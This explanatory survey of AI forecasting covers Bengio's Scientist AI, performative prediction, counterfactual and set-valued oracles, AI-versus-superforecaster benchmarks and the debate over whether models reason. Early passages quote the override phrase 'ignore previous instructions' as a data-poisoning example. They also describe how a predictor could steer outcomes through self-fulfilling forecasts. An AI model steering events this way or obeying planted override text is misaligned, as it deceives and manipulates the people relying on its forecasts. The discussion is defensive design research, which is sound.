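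ELK, in the talk's title, stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model's answers to reflect what it has learned. Bengio claims only a partial solution. He argues that with enough data and computing power, the system's confident answers can be trusted, though it may fail to report something it could work out. This may be enough for a guardrail, which can block an action whenever the Predictor's answer is uncertain.

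Another questioner worried that attackers could plant false statements in the data. Bengio answered that doubtful text would enter the data only as a record of who wrote it. In the paper, he and his colleagues expect this to give some protection, since an instruction such as "ignore previous instructions" would also be treated as just something somebody wrote. They don't rule out attacks on the contextualization program itself.

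*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a blog post from outside the project that predates the 2026 paper, argues that the method would fall short in practice and in theory, and that a successful version would have the same alignment failures as AI agents. The second worry has some force, because anyone with a good predictor can ask which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then take it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he intends to build agents in roughly this way, with the same network estimating the chance of harm. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports a more practical criticism, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because leading models are improving so fast and cost so much to match.

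The proposal is so far a design with a conditional proof, and the 2026 paper contains no experiments. In the interview, before the paper came out, Bengio described two experiments he planned. He would train small models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, from scratch, and he would also fine-tune existing models on contextualized data, which is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantees. Both experiments would measure whether the models became more honest without becoming less capable.

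### When a forecast changes the event

A forecast that a shipment will be late doesn't delay the ship. A forecast about a bank can be different. In a bank run, many depositors withdraw their money at once because they expect others to do so, and this can ruin a bank that could have repaid everyone in time. Suppose a forecaster whom depositors trust publishes the chance of a run this week. Here are some invented figures for how they react:

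| Published chance of a run | Actual chance once depositors have read it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 95% |

Assume that the actual chance changes steadily between these rows, and that it is 20% if nobody publishes anything.

A published forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have read it. In this example, 10%, 50% and 90% are all self-consistent, but a small error at 50% grows. Publishing 51% makes the chance 51.5%, and a forecaster who kept revising the figure to match would end up at 90%. Researchers in performative prediction, a term from 2020 work by Perdomo and colleagues, study forecasts that affect what they predict. They call a self-consistent forecast performatively stable. Economists proved in the 1950s that such forecasts exist under fairly general conditions.

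Calibration gives no reason to prefer a 10% forecast of a run on this bank over a 90% forecast. Across many similar banks, a forecaster that always gave a 90% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts would have caused most of the runs.

The Brier score doesn't help choose between 10% and 90% either, because by the earlier formula its expected value is 0.09 for both. Publishing 0% lowers the chance to 5% and gives a better expected score of 0.05. Publishing 100% also gives 0.05. The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumed that the forecast doesn't affect the event, and here it does. Training a system to minimise this score would reward exaggeration, and wouldn't favour calming depositors over frightening them.

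In Scientist AI, the Predictor would estimate the right-hand column of the table by treating each possible publication as an action and forecasting its effect. The scaffold chooses what to publish and must follow written rules that people can audit. If several figures are self-consistent, one permitted rule is to choose the figure with the least predicted harm. Here, that figure is 10%.

Sometimes no figure is self-consistent. Suppose the government guarantees all deposits if the published chance of a bank failing is 50% or more, which cuts the risk to 5%. Otherwise it does nothing, and the risk stays at 60%. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could then publish the figure closest to being self-consistent. That figure is just under 50%, about 10 points below the actual risk, and publishing it would leave the bank without a guarantee. Publishing 60% would be less consistent but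 would trigger the guarantee. A rule based only on consistency can therefore suppress a useful warning.

Bengio and colleagues use a random walk to show the kind of steering their training rule is meant to prevent. A marker moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the probability the Predictor publishes, as long as that is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is self-consistent. A Predictor could therefore steer the marker toward +10 by publishing 60% whenever the marker was to the left of that point and 40% whenever it was to the right.

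The formal version of consequence-invariance requires that training not favour one future over another when the past and the prior treat them alike, as they do here with left and right. If a Predictor with the same symmetry publishes 60% at −3, it must publish 40% at +3, so it can't steer towards +10 from both places. It could still pull the marker towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection covers only outcomes that have an equally likely counterpart, and according to the paper, it is difficult to test from outside whether training has this property.

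### Forecasts for a world without the forecast

An older solution is to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) does this with a counterfactual oracle. On a small, randomly chosen share of occasions, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and automatically rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. On all other occasions, people read the answer and the oracle's reward is zero whatever happens, so it gains nothing by influencing them. Its best strategy is to state the probability that would hold if the answer stayed hidden.

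They tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If the prediction stayed hidden, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If it was public, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 4.2 + 3.6, or 7.8, after a public prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones. This was the intended result, because eliminating the error on public predictions would have required self-consistent predictions, such as 10.5 for that company.

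For the first bank, a counterfactual oracle would report 20%, and the chance would fall to 15% when depositors read the forecast. For the bank that the government might rescue, the oracle would report 60%. The government would then guarantee the deposits, and the run would probably never happen. The forecast would look wrong afterwards, but it would have given the government the information it needed. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about warnings in general, that people usually want them to be self-negating.

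The method has drawbacks. If the system hides one forecast in a hundred, one endangered bank in a hundred gets no warning. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is hidden. And when an answer is hidden, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. The 2021 design avoids hiding real answers by having the system plan as if nobody will read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that can choose only from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe, but it can still make a forecast come true by announcing it.

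### Reporting a range

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because anyone who reads the forecast knows that the premise "nobody reads this" is false. Whether this matters depends on the reader. A government deciding whether to step in needs to know what will happen if it doesn't, and 60% is the right figure for that. A depositor who reads 20% wants to know the chance of a run now that everyone else has read the forecast too.

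Heitzig gives the example of a startup founder whose investors will read the forecast of her success. Either 10% or 90% would turn out to be accurate if the oracle reported it. If the oracle chooses between them, it makes a decision about her future that she never asked it to make. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a set of probabilities, using a rule that leaves it no choice about what to report.

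Under the rule, a reader may accept all or any part of the oracle's set of probabilities, and the resulting chance must always lie in the set. Every value in the set must also result from some such reading. Many sets can meet these conditions, and the oracle reports the smallest, which exists by a theorem of Knaster and Tarski. To find it, a program starts with the chance that results from giving no answer, then repeatedly adds the chances that would result from publishing each part of the set so far. In some cases this process approaches the answer but never reaches it, so Heitzig gives a version with rounding that always finishes.

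If the answer has to be an interval, the oracle can start with the chance without a forecast, work out what the chance would become if that figure were published, and repeat this with each new figure. The interval runs from the first figure to the value the sequence approaches. This works if a higher published figure never lowers the actual chance, and if publishing a range never produces a chance outside those that its individual figures would produce. For the first bank, the chance without a forecast is 20%. Publishing 20% would make it 15%, publishing 15% would make it 12.5%, and the sequence approaches 10%, so the oracle reports "10% to 20%". If the chance without a forecast had been 60%, the sequence would have risen towards 90%, and the oracle would have reported "60% to 90%".

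The first report leaves out the 90% figure, which would also have proved correct. Heitzig's second version includes every self-consistent figure, but the resulting range of "10% to 90%" gives a depositor almost no information. The oracle's designers have to decide in advance which version to use, so they make the choice instead of the oracle. A range could be more useful in a guardrail, which could release an answer only if the highest estimate of harm was acceptable.

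Both versions, like the scaffold in Scientist AI, need good estimates of how people would react to forecasts that nobody publishes. Each bank provides only one outcome, for the figure its depositors saw, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate the outcomes for other figures.

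## How accurate the forecasts are, and how much they copy from people

By December 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters, and no public test could show which were ahead. These systems are language models inside elaborate scaffolds. Most of them can look up what human forecasters and traders already think, so some of their accuracy may come from those people.

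### Likely parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench asks 500 questions in each round. Half are market questions, from sites such as Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus, and half are dataset questions, which are generated by a program. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

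If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The figures were 16% and 15% for xAI's entries and 14% for Google DeepMind's. None of these is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. The Institute accepts that the results are better evidence of equal accuracy than of an AI lead.

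Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. The Institute considers these the better test of human-like skill because many concern one-off events. Dataset questions mostly involve looking up figures and working out base rates, which suits language models. AI had caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 entries were ahead of them in a provisional ranking by July.

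*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports overall Brier Index scores for the autumn of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people, and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. A score of 68.9 is much better than guessing but far from perfect. A forecaster would also get this score by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that didn't.

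The human score comes from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. In *The Copier Line*, a reanalysis published under a pseudonym, Dominus (2026) counts 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset questions in that set. The two kinds carry equal weight, so the 57 market questions determine half of the human score. The AI systems answered later questions, so the benchmark has to adjust for difficulty. For each market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from the squared error of the forecast. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on questions where the price scored 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Cassi's difference was −0.0220.

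Cassi's system beat 2026 market prices by slightly more than the superforecasters beat 2024 prices. The difference of 0.0047 is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the superforecasters' margin alone runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016. The comparison also assumes that prices were equally accurate in both periods. If they have become more accurate, perhaps because some traders now use AI, Cassi's system had a harder standard to beat.

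The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Harford wrote in October that it was still gathering human forecasts, and it seems not to have published any results by early December.

### Metaculus' contests with professionals

Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human baseline by having people forecast afresh. In its FutureEval tournaments, ten professional forecasters, known as Pros, answer some of the same new questions as the bots. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. It picks the ten bots that did best on the remaining questions, combines the forecasts within each team, usually by taking the median, and compares the two results. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' head-to-head score is

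100 × ln(b/p)

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what actually happened. If a company files for a stock-market listing after the bots gave this a 72% chance and the Pros 80%, the bots score 100 × ln 0.9, or about −10.5. A score of zero means a tie.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
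| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The intervals up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the summer result and its p-value of 0.935, and the last interval is an approximation based on that p-value. Two equally good teams would almost always differ by at least 0.26 points through luck, but the interval is wide enough that either team could be several points better. The improvement since spring could also be luck (p = 0.784). The large change came between the middle of 2025 and early 2026, but Metaculus held no contest between bots and Pros during that time, so it is hard to say when the gap closed.

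The bots and the Pros tied on average, but their results differed between questions. In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. The bots were behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple choice (−5.02) and ahead on numeric questions (+3.47), though Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

Individual professionals have done better against individual bots than the professional team has against the bot team. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. One possible explanation is that the bots' errors varied more than the Pros' errors, so combining the bots' forecasts cancelled more error. The best spring bot scored −4.51, well below the bot team's −1.25. Combining works only among good forecasters, however, and the median of all 274 bots' forecasts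 in summer scored −12.08.

The Pros on the human side of the comparison also use language models, according to Metaculus's May 2026 review of AI forecasting. The review cites an experiment with 991 people in which a GPT-4 Turbo assistant improved accuracy by 24–28%. FutureEval therefore measures whether AI systems can match skilled people who may have AI help. An employer would probably want that comparison, but it can't show how well people forecast without AI.

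### The Metaculus Cup

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament of about fifty questions. In spring 2026, people took the first two places, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten. On 20 August, with the tournament still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, the best human had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places.

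de Neufville, who works with Preseen, regards such standings as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind partly because he now thinks that judgment matters less than he had supposed, and that people often rely on it because proper analysis would take too long. An AI agent can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

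A ranking based on fifty questions depends a great deal on luck. Partway through the summer, only two of the people and two of the AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. A high rank can also be misleading. A simple bot run by Metaculus came 33rd among 1,130 people in spring, which put it in the top 3%, but most of those people answered only some of the questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of them, the bot was still 33rd.

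By November, Alexander thought that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on ordinary questions, and that general assistants such as ChatGPT were about six months behind the specialised systems. The FutureEval results support the claim that AI forecasters equal top humans, but not yet that they beat them.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) disputes the claim of parity on ForecastBench. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute, as do the companies that sell AI forecasts. It objects that the human baseline dates from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news arrives. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams did better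 than individuals.

The third complaint is about the questions. One of the Institute's examples of a market question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which a sports database can settle. Good Judgment's clients instead ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, for which there is little data.

The Institute had already acknowledged the age of its baseline and announced the new round. Good Judgment replies that another round run the same way would go out of date just as quickly. FutureEval is a better reply, because its Pros answer new questions every season. Good Judgment cited the Pros' lead "by a large margin" as evidence for its side. That was true of the results available in July, but Metaculus published the spring result in September and the summer result in December, and neither shows a significant difference.

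The complaint about forecasters working alone is partly right. ForecastBench compares each AI system with the median forecast of the 39 superforecasters, which removes much of their individual error. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* thought this was unfair to the AI because it compared a single language model with a crowd, though the leading AI entries now combine several models too. But taking a median doesn't spread information among forecasters as discussion can. If one superforecaster finds a decisive court filing and the other 38 miss it, the median hardly moves, while in a discussion all of them might change their forecasts.

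The objection about question choice is harder to answer because none of these public tests consists mainly of questions that decision makers bring to forecasters. Good Judgment reports that language models have not matched superforecasters in its client work, but acknowledges that the sample is small.

Readers who follow the dispute through the published scores can easily go wrong. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed to the superforecasters' lead of 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August, their score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts were the same ones from 2024. Dominus traced the fall to the formula for the market score:

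100 × (1 − √(a + C))

Here a is the forecaster's average difference from the market price, and C is the average squared error of the price over all the questions. The superforecasters' a stayed at −0.0173, but C rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions resolved. On the same scale, Cassi's 76.6 in August was therefore better than the superforecasters' 80.3 in April.

### Submitting the price one was shown

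Good Judgment also complains that nobody had examined whether the best systems forecast independently or just restate market prices. ForecastBench's prompts for market questions can include the price from ten days before the forecast is due. Good Judgment cites earlier work by the Institute in which GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

Dominus proposes judging a forecaster against the price it was given, since it could submit that price without knowing anything about the event. Over many questions, the forecaster will do better than the price if its changes to the price reflect real information, and worse if they are mostly noise.

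In August 2026, submitting the market price shown would have scored about 70.9 on the Brier Index for market questions. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better than that. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points above 70.9, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 points above it.

Dominus also tested whether each entry's difference from the market could be luck, by repeatedly resampling the questions it had answered. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. Before the correction, about 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and two of them, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017), seemed to beat it. If all of these entries were exactly as good as the market, about two would still seem to beat it by chance.

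Dominus argues that these two results need no correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, but the Institute singled out Cassi's system because it led a ranking based on largely the same questions. The p-value for Cassi's system therefore probably overstates the evidence.

*The Copier Line* describes the 442 entries as worse than the price given in their prompts, which is slightly too harsh. The benchmark's scores use the price on the day the forecast was due, ten days after the one in the prompt. The later price had a Brier score of 0.0767, against 0.0843 for the earlier one, so an entry could improve on the price in its prompt and still do worse than the one used for scoring. The count of 204 out of 273 uses the earlier price and is the fairer comparison, though it doesn't account for luck.

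The superforecasters also saw the market price on all 90 of their market questions, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Both the human and AI forecasters were adjusting a figure that other people had produced, so their scores on these questions measure how well they improve on a consensus. Those scores offer little reassurance about forecasts for events that have no market price, such as whether a shipper's consignment will arrive on time.

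### Resemblance and copying

The Institute runs its own basic models twice on the same questions, with and without the price. According to Dominus, these models score 51.5 on market questions without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time. With the price they score 68.1, which is still worse than submitting the price unchanged. The price clearly causes most of these models' accuracy. They are simpler than the competing systems, which can search for evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much Cassi's system depends on prices.

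Outside teams don't disclose what they put in their prompts, so the only evidence of copying is how closely their forecasts match the market price. Two thirds of one anonymous system's forecasts were within half a percentage point of that price. This suggests copying, but half of all the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and anyone who reads the news will also give 99% to an event that has almost happened. Dominus says that a resemblance to the price can't reveal how a system arrived at its forecast.

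Statistical methods can't easily settle the matter either. A common one predicts outcomes from the price and the forecast together, to estimate how much weight the forecast should get once the price is known. The preprint *Beyond Brier* finds this weight too noisy to rank models. Rankings based on the weight, estimated on random halves of the questions, had a reliability of 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score. If a model nearly copies the price, the two inputs are almost identical and the calculation can't separate their effects.

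According to Good Judgment's summary, the *Financial Times* compared an AI system's forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024 with market prices and superforecasters' forecasts. The AI did as well as the market but no better. According to its explanation for April 2026, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. The newspaper concluded that the AI couldn't yet recognise where the market was wrong.

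Good Judgment adds that before the Fed's September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a rate cut, which did happen, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was for a time below 90%. This is thin evidence of better judgment, since moving from 92% to 100% improves the squared error by only 0.0064, and a forecaster who is always very confident will score well until one of those forecasts is wrong. The Fed makes about eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen decisions.

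Trading profits are evidence against pure copying, because a trader who agrees with every price has no reason to bet. Astral Codex Ten reports that the founder of one AI forecasting company turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. This is compatible with the ForecastBench results, because entrants there have to answer nearly every question, and on most of them the market price is already right or close to it. A trading system can scan hundreds of markets a week and bet only where it finds a mistake. The founder didn't expect to repeat his success, because his system had used up most of the easy opportunities and competitors now had similar systems.

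The clearest evidence that AI systems do more than repeat people's forecasts comes from questions where they have no human forecast to copy. ForecastBench's dataset questions have no market price, and AI systems do better against superforecasters on these than on any other questions. In FutureEval, the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts, though they may find prices for similar questions when they search the web. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, models added about twice as much to existing forecasts when they hadn't seen those forecasts first. This also suggests that the models have some information of their own and use less of it when given a consensus.

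### Outcomes that leak into backtests

ForecastBench and FutureEval use questions that nobody can answer yet. Many researchers prefer backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened, because they can score the results immediately. The danger is that the model may have access to the outcome. Metaculus' review draws on a 2025 paper by Paleka and colleagues about this and other pitfalls.

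The simplest leak is through training data, which may contain the answer if it extends past the date of the forecast. Telling the model to ignore what it knows works poorly. The review cites an experiment in which models told to pretend ignorance had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models that really didn't know. Searching the web creates another leak. A search restricted to pages from before March may return an article that its publisher updated in April, or one that the search engine dated wrongly.

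The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2026 collects questions that have already resolved, including one about whether a minister will resign by 2030. If she were still in office, the question would still be open, so its inclusion almost guarantees that the answer is yes. A model that uses this clue can score well without any information about the minister.

Small leaks matter because the claimed advantages are small. On two past rounds of ForecastBench, where lower scores are better, AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 and the superforecasters' median scored 0.111. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. If those results revealed the outcomes of 3% of the questions, and the system scored a perfect 0 on each, that alone would lower an average of 0.111 to 0.108. The system reads many results for each question, so 1.65% of the results could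 easily affect 3% of the questions. The developers also ran a live test on 64 markets, but they compared the system with market prices, not superforecasters, and acknowledged that 64 markets were too few to show which was more accurate.

An earlier claim that a system had beaten the human crowd also depended on a statistical correction for miscalibration, which the developers applied to the system's forecasts but not to the crowd's. On 177 Metaculus questions, the system scored 0.0934 with the correction and 0.0999 without it, while the crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). Halawi found that the result didn't hold on another set of questions.

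Metaculus concluded in May that no claim of parity based on backtests had ruled out both leakage and chance. Live results since then make parity much more credible, but they don't resolve those problems in the older studies. The *Financial Times* test was also a backtest, although the newspaper accounted for the model's knowledge cutoff.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Skill on ordinary questions has not carried over to forecasts about AI itself. Alexander calls the field an anomaly, because leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem before the end of the year. The Millennium Problems are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. In November, a proof produced with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

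Other forecasts had also placed such a result much later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) surveyed 339 experts, and the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or help substantially in solving one, by 2040. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the median answer in June 2026 was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered. The question also requires the AI to work independently and the proof to be published in a peer-reviewed journal, so a proof people produced with AI help might not count.

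One such miss proves little, because about one in twenty of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance will happen. A run of misses in the same direction is more worrying, but it is weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses, because they may all come from one mistake. Someone who underestimates the pace of AI, for example, will be wrong about mathematics, programming and science all at once. Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a problem at all.

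The usual advice to start from base rates may be part of the problem. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium Problem in the 26 years since the prizes were announced, a rate of about 4% a year. A forecaster who started there and adjusted a little would end up near 5%. But nearly all of that record comes from a time when no AI could do research mathematics, so it is a poor guide to 2026. The standard prompt for Metaculus' own bots includes the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". This is bad advice for forecasting a technology that is changing quickly, though it is sound for elections in stable countries. Language models are at a further disadvantage because their training data describes older and weaker AI systems than the ones they are asked about.

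Extending a measured trend has sometimes worked better. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute drew a straight line through the models' scores on ForecastBench and projected that the models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The announcement of likely parity came in July 2026, four months before the central estimate. Before AI first solved a Millennium Problem, there was no comparable series of scores to extend, only a count of solutions that had stayed at zero.

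Alexander notes that AI experts have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. He also describes the 5% as the view of both human and AI forecasters. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that the forecast is right if the AI systems start from the same historical record, follow the same advice about the status quo, and read the human forecasts before making their own.

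## The objection that models imitate reasoning without doing it

A system could match superforecasters on hundreds of questions without reasoning about any of them, for instance by repeating market prices. Language models also write out arguments for their forecasts, with base rates and reasons on both sides. Sceptics think the models have only learned what such arguments look like, and that writing a convincing one is poor evidence of reasoning.

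Whether the sceptics are right depends on what counts as reasoning. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) defines logical reasoning as a person or machine using logical steps to reach a novel goal. On this definition, a machine doesn't have to be conscious to reason, but it has to work the answer out instead of recalling it, so a correct answer alone doesn't settle the question. Sceptics have argued from how developers train the models, from the mistakes the models make, from what their explanations leave out, and from how they seem to reach verdicts. These arguments are separate, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

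### The argument from training

The objection is that a language model asked for a forecast produces forecast-like text without reasoning about the event. It rests on two premises. The first is that a model learns only from text and is trained only to predict how text continues. The second is that a system trained this way can learn only which words tend to follow which.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues make the best-known version of this objection in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They argue that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that the training data contains only the forms. They describe a language model as stitching together forms it has observed "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". The text seems coherent, they argue, because readers are used to interpreting words as someone's attempt to communicate, so they supply the meaning themselves. They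 also point to early models that did well on tests of language understanding by exploiting accidental clues in the questions.

In *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 post, Bender explains that the phrase "stochastic parrot" describes language models used to produce text, and denies ever having applied it to AI in general. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the broader claim that language models are walks on a graph of linguistic transitions and do not form beliefs or models of the world.

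The usual reply is that a training objective specifies what a network has to achieve and leaves open how it does so. Suppose a model learns from port logs in which every entry is either "late" or "on time". In half of the logs, the dockworkers are on strike throughout, and 90% of the entries are "late". In the other half they are working, and 20% are "late". The logs never mention strikes. If s is the probability of a strike given the entries so far, the best probability for "late" as the next entry is

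0.9s + 0.2(1−s) = 0.2 + 0.7s

After one "late", Bayes' rule puts the probability of a strike, s, at 0.45/0.55, or 82%, so the next entry has a 77% chance of being "late". If the second entry is "on time", s falls to 36% and the chance of "late" to 45%. Subtracting 0.2 from the predicted chance of "late" and dividing by 0.7 gives s. A network that always gives the correct probability for the next entry must therefore carry the same information as an estimate of whether there is a strike, even though it was trained only on the phrases "late" and "on time".

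*What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2024) derives results of this kind for three types of sequence. For example, when a hidden state that changes over time generates the sequence, the predictor's internal summary only needs to represent the posterior distribution over that state. These results concern ideal predictors of simple sequences, and real networks may fall well short. But Tsvilodub and colleagues found estimates of a user's preferences inside the models trained to recommend flights. A more serious limitation is that the hidden cause of a text is often its author's opinion, so an excellent text predictor might model people's opinions about strikes in detail while modeling strikes themselves poorly.

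The first premise is also out of date. Developers now reward models for correct answers in mathematics and programming, and Turtel and colleagues rewarded them for accurate forecasts. Such a model still produces one token at a time, but the tokens can serve as working memory. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (2026) proves how much this can help for artificial languages in which each text grows like a branching tree. A model without working memory needs a context that grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas for a model with it, doubling the length adds only a fixed amount to the memory required. The theorem establishes that a suitable model exists, and therefore that writing intermediate steps can be more than decoration, but it does not establish that training will find such a model.

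None of this shows that a model understands the word "strike" as a docker does, so Bender and Gebru's point about meaning may still hold in that sense. But the outcome connects a forecast to the world, whatever the model means by its words. If the question is whether a ship will arrive late, the model's probability is scored against whether it does.

### The argument from brittleness

Language models often solve a problem and then fail when its irrelevant details change. Someone who solved it by reasoning should still get it right, so sceptics conclude that the models must be matching problems to familiar patterns.

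McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted such failures from the way models are trained. A next-word predictor should do better when the task is common in its training text and when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if neither affects the logic. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. Here are some of GPT-4's results:

| Task | What changes | Accuracy, likelier case | Accuracy, less likely case |
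|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | How likely the decoded text is | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | How likely the reversed text is | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | How common the variant of Pig Latin is | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher | How likely the original sentence is | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4 correctly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when each letter had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet. When the same sentence was shifted 12 places, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common online as a shift of 12. GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

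A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Training for reasoning had reduced the effect of the answer's or task's probability but had not removed it. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters, a much rarer task, 99.9% of the time. On ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to write longer chains of thought when the answer was unlikely.

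Some sensitivity to probability is reasonable. A person reading a smudged letter guesses likely words, and a forecaster should start from a base rate. But GPT-4 erred in the cipher test because the likelihood of a sentence overrode evidence that determined the answer exactly. A forecaster with the same fault might give an unusual event too low a probability even after decisive evidence for it has appeared.

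#### School mathematics with the numbers changed

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They made 50 versions of each question, giving 50 new test sets, and tested 25 models. Twenty-one models did noticeably better on the original questions than on the typical new set. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did, and adding more steps lowered it further. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

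They also pointed out that the small model Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores on the 50 sets differed by more than 12 percentage points. Chance alone could produce a gap that large. If a solver made mistakes at random on one problem in five, its best and worst scores over 50 sets of 100 questions would typically be about 18 points apart.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open models, treating the 50 versions of each question as related rather than independent. Only eight models changed significantly. Contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported, the new questions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, and only four of the eight changes remained significant after adjusting for this. With only 100 original questions, the retest could easily miss a real but modest drop, so it weakens the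 original claim but doesn't show that there was no effect.

Memorised answers don't easily explain even the original results. Changing the numbers changes the answer, so a model that had only stored the old answers would get almost every new version wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy barely dropped. The models must have had methods that worked for new numbers, even if some were unreliable.

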